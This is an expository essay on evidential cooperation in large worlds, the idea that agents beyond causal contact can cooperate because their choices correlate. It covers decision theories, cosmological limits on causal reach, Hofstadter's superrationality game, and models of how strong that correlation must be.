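# Acausal Cooperation and Values About Regions Beyond Causal Reach

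## Universalist values, causal reach and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal on the border between decision theory and ethics, for agents who care about what happens in parts of the universe they can never affect. According to the proposal, such an agent can still do something for her values in those places by adopting a policy of helping other value systems in the region she does control. Her adopting this policy is evidence that agents elsewhere who reason as she does have adopted it too, and some of them will be able to help her values. No signal passes between these agents. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* set out the idea at length in 2017 under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), where "multiverse" covers any universe large enough to hold very many agents. CLR's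 *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned with reducing suffering), uses the newer name for the same work.

It is a roundabout way of getting what one wants, and its appeal depends on what kind of thing one wants.

### Universalist and parochial values

A universalist value gives equal weight to what happens in every region, whoever controls it. For example, someone might want less involuntary suffering and care as much about a creature's pain in a galaxy we can never observe as in the next street. A parochial value counts only the holder's own region, group or kind, as when someone wants their own nation to flourish and doesn't care how anyone else fares.

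Two people in distant galaxies share a goal if both want total suffering to fall, but not if each wants their own galaxy to prosper, even though they would describe that wish in the same words.

Many ethical theories are universalist. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* explains that suffering, or a thwarted preference, is bad for whoever undergoes it regardless of where or when, so most versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, give distance no weight. People's behaviour is more mixed. Oesterheld points out that most people in rich countries would pull a drowning child out of a nearby pond, yet they give fairly little to charity and prefer local causes even where the money would do more abroad. He infers that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about near events than far ones. That seems roughly right, though some of the behaviour may come from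 habit, or from doubt that distant help arrives, rather than from a settled view that distant people matter less. One person can hold both kinds of value, and ECL addresses only the universalist values.

### How much of the universe anyone can affect

Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of our universe is accelerating, so a signal sent today will never reach sufficiently distant places. In a static universe, it would eventually reach any given place.

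Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calculates where the barrier lies using ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration. Cosmologists often use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion, so a galaxy now ten billion light years away always stays at that comoving distance. Measured this way, light appears to slow down, because each comoving light year corresponds to more and more real space. Real distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years, so light can cover only a finite comoving distance, however long it travels. A ray released at the Big Bang could cover at most 62.9 billion comoving light years. It would have covered 46.4 billion by now, which leaves 16.5 billion as the limit for anything that sets out today. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives the same total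 of 62.9 billion but puts the distance covered so far at 46.2 billion.

Our causal reach extends at most 16.5 billion light years from Earth. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of the roughly 400 billion in the observable universe. Each year it loses about three galaxies and one part in five billion of its volume. In about 150 billion years, nothing outside our Local Group of 55 galaxies will be within reach.

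These are upper bounds because they assume travel at the speed of light. Reachable distance is proportional to speed, and volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

Ord also notes that if two civilisations are now more than 33 billion light years apart, nothing that either does from now on can affect any place that the other can affect, so their descendants could never meet. Cosmologists generally believe that the pattern of galaxies carries on much the same outside all these spheres, and *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part. If the universe is only that large, the affectable universe is well under 1% of it.

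This limit on causal reach depends on dark energy staying constant, or nearly so. Physicists describe dark energy with a parameter called *w*, which equals −1 in ΛCDM. The estimates that Ord relies on put *w* within about 10% of that value, and any value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave only a finite number of galaxies in reach. Above −1/3, a ray of light could pass arbitrarily many galaxies. Even then, Ord expects that an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others that had arisen independently, and would end up with a finite region. Most of the cosmos that a universalist cares about would still be controlled by others.

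### What full control leaves open

Suppose a universalist's civilisation spreads at the speed of light to all 20 billion galaxies it can reach and runs each of them exactly as she wants. This would fully satisfy someone who cares only about that region, but the universalist also cares about what happens beyond it. Her civilisation has settled less than a twentieth of the galaxies now in the observable universe, and a far smaller share of the whole universe. Other agents or natural processes determine what happens everywhere else.

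What this means for her choices depends on the form of her value.

Some universalist values are additively separable, meaning that the total is a sum of separate contributions from each region. Total welfare is the standard example. If *v₁* is the welfare in an agent's own region and *v₂* to *vₙ* the welfare in the others, she wants *v₁* + *v₂* + … + *vₙ* to be as large as possible. Nearly all of that sum lies outside her causal reach. If she considers only what she can cause, the distant terms are constant, so she should make *v₁* as large as she can, whatever happens elsewhere. The distant terms would affect her decision only if her choice had some non-causal bearing on them.

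Other universalist values, such as average welfare, concern the whole and are not a sum of separate values for each region. Suppose 99 billion people live elsewhere with an average welfare of 50, and an agent could create another billion people with a welfare of 40. Doing so would raise total welfare but lower the average from 50 to 49.9. If the people elsewhere had an average welfare of 30, the same act would raise the average to 30.1. An agent who cares about average welfare therefore has to form a view about places she will never see before she can decide how to act locally.

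Some people's values require that something happen in at least one region, or in none. When there are many regions, what happens in any one of them is unlikely to decide whether such a value is satisfied. Imagine someone who wants at least one civilisation to produce great music, in a universe of 1,000 regions that each have an independent 1% chance of doing so. Success in her own region makes a difference only if the other 999 all fail, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the power 999, or about one in 23,000. The same calculation applies if she wants a certain atrocity to happen nowhere and each region has a 1% chance of it, because preventing it in her own region secures what she wants only if it happens in none of the other 999. With more regions the chance soon becomes negligible. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, defend the extreme case,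 in which every history with a nonzero probability takes place in infinitely many regions. If they are right about the physics, everything possible happens somewhere whatever anyone does, so nobody can affect whether values of either kind are satisfied.

For all of these values, including the additive ones, most of what matters to the holder depends on choices she cannot causally influence. Decision theorists use the prisoner's dilemma against a copy as a simple model of this situation.

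### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version considered here, the other player is a copy who reasons in the same way from the same considerations, and both players know this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the payoffs below, in dollars. Each player cares only about her own money.

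| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1,000,000 each | Agent 0, copy 1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 1,001,000, copy 0 | 1,000 each |

Three theories of rational choice apply to the agent's decision. Under all three, she should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

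Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her copy is in another room and her choice has no effect on the copy, so she assigns the same probability, *p*, to the copy cooperating whichever act she considers. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000 × *p* dollars, and defecting is worth 1,001,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever the value of *p*, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1,000 dollars.

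An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. She therefore considers the chance that the copy cooperates given that she cooperates, and the chance that it cooperates given that she defects. Against an exact copy, those chances are 1 and 0. As CLR argues, if both players are deterministic and run the same procedure on the same problem, it is contradictory to suppose that they reach opposite conclusions. This rules out the two cells of the table in which the players act differently. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000 dollars and defecting 1,000, so she cooperates.

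Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses as if she were setting that output wherever the function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two players to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one of them correctly giving a different answer. The agent's copy computes the same function as she does, so either both cooperate or both defect. Since she gets 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, she cooperates.

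EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has some other source. In a well-known (and medically false) example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute her decision. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formally distinguishes FDT from CDT by having the CDT agent intervene on a single act and the FDT agent on the rule that produces the act. This also reveals a problem for FDT, since the copy's rule is not a physical effect of the agent's rule. FDT therefore needs a notion of one thing following *logically* from another, and nobody has a finished formal theory of that. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the gap and call it the main drawback of FDT relative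 to CDT.

A CDT agent can be sure that her copy will choose as she does, expect to walk away with 1,000 dollars, and still hold that her choice has no effect on the copy's. The theories disagree about whether the correlation gives her a reason to cooperate, and philosophers remain divided on that.

An FDT agent cooperates with her copy because they share a decision function, not out of kindness. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that she defects against a CDT agent in the same game, because he does not share her decision function and will defect regardless.

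### From a copy to a near-copy

Exact copies are rare, so the argument is of little use unless it also holds when the players differ somewhat. Oesterheld imagines near-copies whose differences do not affect their reasoning. One of them might have forgotten a childhood memory, be better at basketball, or read the rules of the game in a different typeface. The agent can no longer be certain that the other player will make the same choice as her, but she can still be confident of it.

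Let *q* be the probability that the near-copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000 × *q*, and defecting is worth 1,001,000 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000 × *q*. At *q* = 0.8, a degree of likeness that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* also considers, cooperating is worth 800,000 dollars and defecting 201,000. The two are equal at *q* = 0.5005, so with these payoffs an EDT agent should cooperate with anyone whose choice is even slightly more likely than not to match hers. An FDT agent should do the same if the match comes from shared reasoning. The threshold is that low only because defecting gains the agent just 1,000 dollars, while the other's cooperation is worth 1,000,000 to her. A CDT agent still gains 1,000 dollars by defecting.

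According to CLR, two situations have to be alike only in the things that bear on the decision. If one player has to press a red button and the other a blue one, the colour is very unlikely to change what either does, but a difference in whether they expect to gain or lose from pressing certainly will. On this view, the kind of prize matters much less. If one player is playing for apples and the other for money, and each wants her prize equally badly, they face the same problem, and there is no obvious reason for them to reason about it differently.

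ECL depends on this last step. Two players who wanted exactly the same outcome would face no dilemma, because each would serve her own goal by serving the other's. The argument becomes interesting when the players reason alike but want different things. How often this happens is an open question. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) suspects that agents are much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not.

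Distance, however, played no part in the case for cooperating, which would be the same whether the rooms were next door to each other or a galaxy apart. Yudkowsky and Soares note that two calculators on different sides of the universe would give the same answer to a sum, and that humans and aliens might likewise independently arrive at the same decision theory. Ord calculates that places more than 125.8 billion light years apart have had no causal connection since the universe's present expansion began and never will, but two calculators that far apart would still give the same answer.

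Deciding how to treat other people's values is not like calculating a sum, however, and a stranger beyond the edge of the affectable universe is much less like the agent than a near-copy with a different childhood memory. Does the reasoning that favours cooperating with a copy also apply to such strangers, whom the agent can never meet and who may want quite different things?

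## How a policy chosen here can be evidence of policies chosen elsewhere

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he ran in 1983 with twenty of his friends. They were not copies of one another, and each could win money only for themselves, so the game was closer to a dilemma between strangers than a dilemma against a copy is. Oesterheld retells it as a "donation game" with simpler payoffs.

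Twenty players receive the same letter from Hofstadter. Each replies C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. Sending C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all twenty cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $38 + $5 = $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting, so a CDT agent defects. Hofstadter ends the letter by explaining that he picked these players because they reason well, and alike, about odd problems of this sort.

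Oesterheld thinks they should cooperate, because a player who cooperates should expect more of the other nineteen to cooperate than one who defects. Hofstadter makes a stronger claim. He argues that if reasoning can settle the matter at all, everyone who reasons properly will reach the same answer, just as two students in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. All twenty will then send the same letter, so each player only has to ask whether she would prefer everyone to cooperate or everyone to defect. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar reasoning rather than shared rationality, because outside a thought experiment nobody can guarantee that all the players are rational.

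### What Hofstadter's friends did

In the real game, each friend's letter counted as a move in a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would have earned $95.

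Hofstadter hoped all twenty friends would cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, so even the defectors did worse than if everyone had cooperated.

Most of the defectors whom Hofstadter quotes gave the causal argument. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate, but he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Robert Axelrod, whose work showed how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Most of the cooperators didn't use Hofstadter's reasoning either. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sold it, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

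Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning that Hofstadter wanted. He assumed that everyone was thinking the same way he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and inferred that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then calculated that a defector in such a group would earn about three times as much as a cooperator, and defected. He had used his own inclination as evidence of what the others would do, but he did not treat his final choice as evidence in the same way.

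The game is therefore poor evidence that people reason superrationally, and Oesterheld concludes that these players did not. It fits better with the weaker claim that similar people under similar pressures choose in similar proportions without affecting one another. Hofstadter points out that the first seven answers he describes split 5 to 2 for defection, which scales to roughly 14 to 6 for twenty players. He knew the final count when he wrote this, so the extrapolation illustrates the claim but did not predict the result.

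Experimental results also suggest that some people treat their own choice as evidence of what others choose. Oesterheld cites a study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 97% of players in a prisoner's dilemma defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84% defected after learning that the other had cooperated. When they did not know what the other had done, only 63% defected. Players who treat their own choice as evidence should cooperate most when they don't know the other's choice, because only then is the evidence useful. If they merely wanted to return favours, they should cooperate most after learning that the other had cooperated. Psychologists usually attribute the pattern to irrationality, though, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in daily life.

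He illustrates the role of ignorance with a variant of the donation game. A player is about to mail a postcard marked C, for "cooperate", when a postal clerk tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The clerk is almost perfect at predicting how people answer Hofstadter's letters. Her own choice is now almost no evidence of what the others will choose, so the argument for cooperating no longer holds. The clerk tells every player something similar, and nearly all of them defect. The information is useful to each player individually, but together they end up poorer than if none of them had received it.

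The argument for acausal cooperation might work better with distant civilisations than with neighbours. We usually know a lot about what our neighbours will do, from their past behaviour and from what they tell us, so our own choice adds little evidence. Our choice might be more informative about a civilisation beyond our causal reach, partly because we will never receive reports about it.

### From twenty players to distant civilisations

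Oesterheld came to the idea of applying superrationality to distant civilisations after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse, and he traces most of its parts to earlier writers. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) gives what Oesterheld considers the most thorough account of superrationality and also discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but does not combine the two. In 2014 Nick Bostrom suggested in passing that building AI systems cooperatively might raise the probability that other civilisations would do the same. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, using Hofstadter's term. Later writers, including Chi and Aldred (2024) in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, call it ECL instead.

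The idea is based on parallels between the donation game and the situation of agents who care about what happens in each other's regions.

| | Donation game | Distant civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| **Players** | Twenty people with the same letter | Agents in regions that cannot affect one another |
| **What each wants** | Money in her own account | More of what she values, in every region |
| **Cooperating** | Forgo $5 so that 19 others get $2 each | Forgo a little of what one values to give others much more of what they value |
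| **Why choices correlate** | Similar reasoning about the letter | Similar reasoning about whether to help other value systems |
| **Causal effect on others' choices** | None | None |

The parallels are not exact. Hofstadter's players learn from his letter that they are alike, and they choose between two labelled options with known payoffs. Distant agents have to work out that the others exist, how similar they are, and which acts would count as cooperating. There are also vastly more agents than in Hofstadter's game, which helps Oesterheld's argument because even a weak correlation with each of very many agents can add up to a large expected effect.

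He does not think the same reasoning changes much on Earth. There are few people here by comparison, and they mostly deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection in the ordinary way. Drescher disagrees and thinks superrationality gives even egoists a reason to treat the people around them well.

Oesterheld's main example is a person whose only goal is to reduce involuntary suffering, and whose region already has very little of it. She can go on reducing it, which is worth 1 unit to her and to other suffering reducers. Or she can do something worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about other things, such as founding a society whose members live happily, make interesting art and do science. The second option is worth nothing to her in itself, so on the face of it she should take the first.

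Now consider an agent in a distant region who cares mainly about art and how interesting things are. His region is already full of interesting things, and he can add little more. But it also contains a great deal of suffering that he and others have ignored, such as war, loneliness, and the pain of wild animals. He could relieve much of it while giving up little of what he cares about. His decision has the same structure as hers, and if he thinks about it as she does, her choice is evidence about his.

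Oesterheld gives no figures for the art lover, but suppose they mirror the suffering reducer's. Each gains 1 unit if both serve only their own values, and 100 if both serve each other's. A CDT agent would not help, because helping leaves her 1 unit worse off whatever the art lover does. An EDT agent who is sure that the art lover will choose as she does expects 100 units if she helps and 1 if she doesn't, so she helps. Even if she is unsure, helping is the better choice as long as it raises the probability that he helps by more than one percentage point, because his help gives her 100 units and she loses 1 by helping him.

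The example depends on it making sense to compare units of suffering reduction with units of art across different agents. Oesterheld acknowledges that such comparisons are difficult but assumes for now that they make sense. The example also depends on both agents having reached the point where further work on their own goal achieves little.

### Why the choice is between policies

The suffering reducer founds a society of artists and scientists, and the art lover ends wars and blood sports. These acts have nothing in common physically. It would not help her to ask whether founding a society makes it more likely that he will found one, since he has plenty of art already. Her act is evidence that he will do something she values only under a description that also fits his act.

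Oesterheld argues that we routinely pick out such descriptions by looking at people's reasons. Suppose Anna hurts her right arm, bandages it with her left and calls a doctor, who examines the right arm. A few days later Bob hurts his left arm. From Anna's case we predict that Bob will use his right arm to bandage his left, even though Anna bandaged her right, and that the doctor will come to Bob. We expect this because Anna acted to stop the bleeding, and Bob has the same reason.

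An act done for a certain reason is evidence only about agents who share that reason. If someone cooperates because of superrationality, their choice is no evidence about what people who reject superrationality will do. In a twenty-player game where the other nineteen are known for making fun of the idea, superrationality therefore gives no reason to cooperate.

The suffering reducer is therefore choosing a policy. Oesterheld words it roughly as helping the goals of other agents wherever this achieves much more for them than it costs one's own values. The policy leads to a new society in her region and to an end to blood sports in the art lover's. Chi and Aldred describe the choice even more abstractly, as whether to commit oneself to acting cooperatively towards other agents who engage in ECL. They imagine a human who writes an article in favour of cooperation, and an alien who changes how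 an AI system is trained so that it takes in more moral perspectives. Each act might benefit the other agent, but it is far from obvious that the two agents are "taking the same decision". They are taking the same decision when they choose whether to make the commitment, and once both have made it, the differences between their later acts no longer matter.

This is plausible, but it requires a lot of the agents. Each has to describe her situation in the abstract way, expect the others to do the same, and then carry out the commitment in a world where no option is labelled "cooperate". Choosing among the many possible ways of being cooperative is a separate problem.

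The abstract description also explains why an agent cannot just choose a policy that favours her. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who notices that his choice is evidence about everyone else's and proposes the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He proposes it because he would like everyone else to cooperate while he defects. The other players don't care about Dennis in particular, but they share his wish to be the exception. If he acts on that wish, he should expect another player, Dana, to exempt herself in the same way, with the result that everyone defects.

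Agents can also follow the same rule and still pursue different goals if the rule contains the word "my". Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a paper on how agents should decide when they do not know which of several copies they are, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". Likewise, agents everywhere can follow the rule "serve my own values" and thereby pull their regions in different directions. For a universalist whose choices correlate with theirs, the alternative is that they all follow a rule without "my".

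A half-hearted version of the policy does not help either. In ordinary cooperation, people respond to what they see, so someone can benefit from looking cooperative while doing little, and rarely benefits from helping a person who will never find out. Distant agents cannot see what the suffering reducer does, so she can gain from her policy only through what it indicates about theirs. If she talks at length about cooperation while quietly pursuing her own goals, that is evidence that they are doing so too. Oesterheld makes the same point about time spent worrying about how others might cheat.

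### Helping agents who cannot help back

So far, the suffering reducer has helped the same agent who helps her. The argument doesn't require this, as Chi and Aldred show with an example of three agents, each of whom can keep some money or give a larger sum to one of the others.

| | Can keep | Can give | Gets if all keep | Gets if all give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1 | $4 to B | $1 | $7 |
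| **B** | $1 | $5 to C | $1 | $4 |
| **C** | $2 | $7 to A | $2 | $5 |

A, B and C all know that they reason very similarly. (Chi and Aldred suggest thinking of them as copies of one language model with nearly identical prompts.) Their physical options differ. A gives by clapping her hands, B by whirring an antenna, and C by stamping a wheel.

B can do nothing for A, so the two cannot bargain. But A sees her choice as one between keeping and giving, and she expects that C, who thinks as she does, sees it the same way. A receives money from C just as C receives money from B, and neither can repay the giver. If A gives, C will probably give too, and A gets $7. If A keeps her dollar, C will probably keep hers, and A gets $1. So A should clap her hands, although B can never return the $4.

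Ordinary reciprocity can sometimes sustain cooperation in a circle, but only if the game is repeated. In Oesterheld's donation circle, each of six players can take $2 or give $5 to the next. Over many rounds, each could copy what her predecessor did to her, so that a defection would eventually come back to the player who started it. A single player who doesn't copy her predecessor is enough to break the chain, and a longer circle makes such a break more likely. Superrational cooperation depends only on the correlation between each player and the one before her, so it works in a single round and in a circle of any length.

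Cooperation can even work without a circle. In the donation ladder, players stand in a line, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next player, without knowing her own position. The first player has no one to give to her, and the last player's gift benefits no one. Suppose there are 100 players and they all choose alike. A player who gives has a 99% chance of having a predecessor, who will also give, so she can expect $4.95, compared with $2 if she takes the money.

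If the players know their positions, cooperation may break down. Player 1 knows that nobody can help her, so she keeps her $2. Player 2 realises this and does the same, then player 3, and so on. Even player 42 defects, but only because he has reasoned through the choices of the 41 players ahead of him. Nearly all of them would have done better if they had settled on giving before they learned their positions. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if she acts on the policy she would have chosen before learning her particular situation. Updateless players keep giving even when they know their positions. For player 1 this means paying $2 for nothing, and whether that is rational is disputed.

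Oesterheld thinks many relations in a large universe look more like the ladder than the circle, because some agents are far more powerful or better informed than others. He describes the leader of a civilisation that comes across a much more primitive one. Her advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. It could neither retaliate nor repay her for sparing it. But she doesn't know where her civilisation ranks, and the leader of a stronger one may be having the same discussion about hers. If that leader reasons as she does, she has a reason to be merciful.

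In a stranger example, the obstacle is a difference in values. Luca cares only about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation cannot give rise to it. He also believes there are entirely computable universes whose inhabitants reason well but, on his view, feel nothing. Nothing they do in their universes could matter to him, but they may well care about what happens in his, and he knows of easy ways to further their values there. Oesterheld argues that he should help them, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he cannot help, will help him.

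A superrational cooperator can safely exclude agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, because she knows that this exclusion will never apply to her, even if other cooperators adopt it too. Excluding anyone else is risky. If a civilisation decides to help only those cooperators who are in a position to help it, it has reason to think that others are adopting similar rules, which may exclude it.

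### What changes, and whose choices matter

Before the suffering reducer adopts the policy, she expects other suffering reducers to work on suffering in their regions and art lovers to work on art in theirs. Her decision to cooperate is evidence that agents with other values will use some of the resources in their regions to reduce suffering. She gains from that reduction, but she reduces less suffering in her own region than she could have.

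Her influence on agents who share her values brings her no comparable benefit, since they would mostly have been reducing suffering anyway, and it may well leave her worse off. Suppose ten suffering reducers and ten art lovers, all in separate regions, each choose between producing 1 unit for their own values and 100 for the other group's, and all twenty choose alike. If they all serve their own values, suffering reduction gains 10 units in total. If they all cooperate, it gains 1,000, all from the art lovers. Now suppose there are 2,000 suffering reducers and still ten art lovers. Suffering reduction gains 2,000 units if everyone serves their own values, but still only 1,000 if everyone cooperates. Cooperation is now the worse policy from her point of view, although the agents reason as much alike as before.

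Oesterheld allows one exception. Agents with the same values may need to coordinate when their goal is not a simple sum over regions. For example, if they all want a certain theorem to be proved somewhere, they would want some civilisations to work on it, but not all.

ECL therefore needs agents who reason like the suffering reducer but want something else. Oesterheld argues that a decision theory does not select an agent's goals, because it is a method for achieving goals, whatever they are. He is replying to the objection that such agents may be rare: if any sufficiently rational agent would discover the same moral truths, all agents with the right decision theory might end up with the same values and have nothing to trade. He imagines a donation game among twenty sadists who receive hours of torturing a victim instead of dollars. If they are similar enough, the same theory that recommends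 cooperation to players who want money also recommends it to them, and cooperating gets each of them more hours, although it would be morally far better if they all defected.

He also gives the real example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who have both written on these questions and agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, but have significantly different values. Two people are a small sample, and both are humans of the same era. The example of the sadists shows that values and decision theory can vary independently in principle, but not how often they do, which is what DiGiovanni's doubts are about.

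### The difference from acausal trade

Writers on decision theory also discuss *acausal trade*, a different way for agents to cooperate without contact. Each agent has a model of the other. If both are computer programs, for example, each might know the other's source code. Each then adopts a policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. This gives them an incentive much like the one in a repeated game, where defecting today means losing the other's cooperation tomorrow.

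The modelling can regress without end, because the first agent has to predict the second, whose decision depends on a prediction of the first. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues showing that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes avoid this regress and cooperate. Humans cannot inspect each other in this way, let alone aliens, so people usually discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent AI systems.

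In ECL, the suffering reducer only needs reason to believe that somewhere there are agents who think about such choices as she does. No one needs a detailed model of any particular agent. Oesterheld suggests that one can regard superrationality as a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' existing knowledge implies that their choices correlate, so they don't have to create the correlation by modelling each other. Armstrong's theory lies somewhere between the two. It relies on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other agents' decisions that become true if the agents hold them. He says agents can establish these linkings by making open promises, but agents who are out of causal contact can't hear each other's promises.

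ECL is far easier to apply without the modelling, which is why Oesterheld recommends it to humans now. But the modelling is also a safeguard, because a trader who adopts the conditional policy and predicts correctly will never cooperate with an agent who defects. The suffering reducer gives up her 1 unit whatever the others do. If she has overestimated how much they reason like her, she gets nothing in return and will never find out.

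## How strong the correlation must be, and whether it is that strong

If the suffering reducer adopts the policy, she certainly loses her 1 unit. Whether she gains more than that depends on her acausal influence, meaning how much her choice changes the probability that distant agents choose the same way. With the art lover, one percentage point was enough, because his help was worth 100 times what she gave up. But her choice is also evidence about agents who share her values. If she does less to reduce suffering so that she can help agents with other values, some of those who share hers probably do the same, and she loses the suffering they would have prevented.

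### When every choice matches

Oesterheld begins with an idealised case in which the choices of *n* superrational agents match perfectly, so either all cooperate or none does. Their goals are independent, so helping one agent neither helps nor harms the others. Each agent can produce *u* units for her own values, or *h* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group.

If an agent serves her own values, all the others serve theirs, and she gets *u* units. If she helps, all *n* agents help, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of picking her. She can then expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh* units, so she should help whenever *kh* is greater than *u*. For example, she should give up 5 units to produce 2 units for each of three agents, because she can then expect 6.

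The size of the group cancels out, and her own values get no priority. If she can help only one agent, she should help him as long as this produces more for him than she could produce for herself. The number of agents outside the group who defect doesn't matter either, since her choice doesn't change theirs.

Oesterheld calls these assumptions unrealistic. He expects most real correlations to be weak, and suggests that many weak correlations have similar implications to a few strong ones, but in this set-up they don't. Suppose her cooperation makes each of the others only one percentage point more likely to cooperate. She still gives up *u* but expects to gain only about 0.01 × *kh*, so helping has to achieve 100 times as much as serving herself. A larger group makes no difference, because every extra agent who might help her is also someone the others might help instead of her.

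The number of agents does matter when many of them hold the same values. A universalist who wants less suffering gains whenever suffering falls anywhere, so help given to one suffering reducer benefits them all. The unit she gives up is then a small part of the total. The important comparison is between her influence on agents who share her values and her influence on agents who don't.

### A million agents

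Chi and Aldred make this comparison in a model with a million agents. Each agent can either take $1 or have $3 shared equally among all million, and everyone spends their money on their own values. Suppose 10,000 of the agents are suffering reducers, and one of them is choosing. Her influence is 0.002 on each of the other suffering reducers, meaning that each is 0.2 percentage points more likely to pick an option if she picks it. Her influence on each of the other 990,000 agents is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

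If she takes the dollar, she can expect about 20 more suffering reducers to take theirs. If she shares, 1% of her $3, or three cents, goes toward reducing suffering. But she can also expect about 990 more agents with other values to share, and three cents from each of them adds up to nearly $30.

| Money that goes to reducing suffering | If she takes $1 | If she shares $3 |
|---|---|---|
| **From her own choice** | $1.00 | $0.03 |
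| **From other suffering reducers** | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| **From agents with other values** | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | about $21 | about $30 |

So she should share. Almost all the benefit of sharing comes from her influence on agents with other values, and almost all the benefit of keeping comes from her influence on agents with her values.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *N* be the number of agents, and let *s* be the number of dollars shared for each dollar that an agent could have kept, which is 3 here. Let *f* be the fraction of agents who share her values. Let *a* be her influence on an agent with the same values, and let *r* be her influence on an agent with other values, divided by *a*.

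If she keeps her dollar, about *fNa* more agents with her values keep theirs, so her values gain *fNa* dollars. If she shares, about *fNa* more agents with her values share, along with (1 − *f*)*Nra* others. Each of them shares *s* dollars, of which a fraction *f* goes to her values. Sharing is therefore worth *fs* × (*fNa* + (1 − *f*)*Nra*). Dividing both amounts by *fNa* shows that she should cooperate if

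*s* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*) > 1.

With Chi and Aldred's numbers, the left-hand side is 3 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 1.5. It falls to 1 when *r* is about 0.33. So when three dollars can be shared for every dollar kept, she should cooperate only if agents with other values are at least a third as responsive to her choice as agents who share her values. The threshold is lower when cooperation produces a larger surplus.

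| Dollars shared per dollar kept | Lowest ratio *r* if 1% share her values | Lowest ratio *r* if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **2** | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| **3** | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| **10** | 0.09 | 0 |

If *r* is 1, any surplus, however small, is enough to justify sharing. If *r* is 0, she should share only if the part of the shared money that goes to her values exceeds the dollar she could have kept, and she would then share even without considering influence.

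When the population is large, the absolute strength of her influence on others doesn't affect which option is better. If she had only half as much influence on everyone else as she thought, both options would lose about half their value. The strength does matter in smaller populations, because her influence on her own choice is always exactly 1. With the same influence figures and only about 94,000 agents, the two options are worth the same, and with fewer agents she should keep the dollar. If her influence were a thousand times weaker, a million agents would be too few to make giving up the dollar worthwhile, but a billion would be enough. The number of agents is a question for cosmology.

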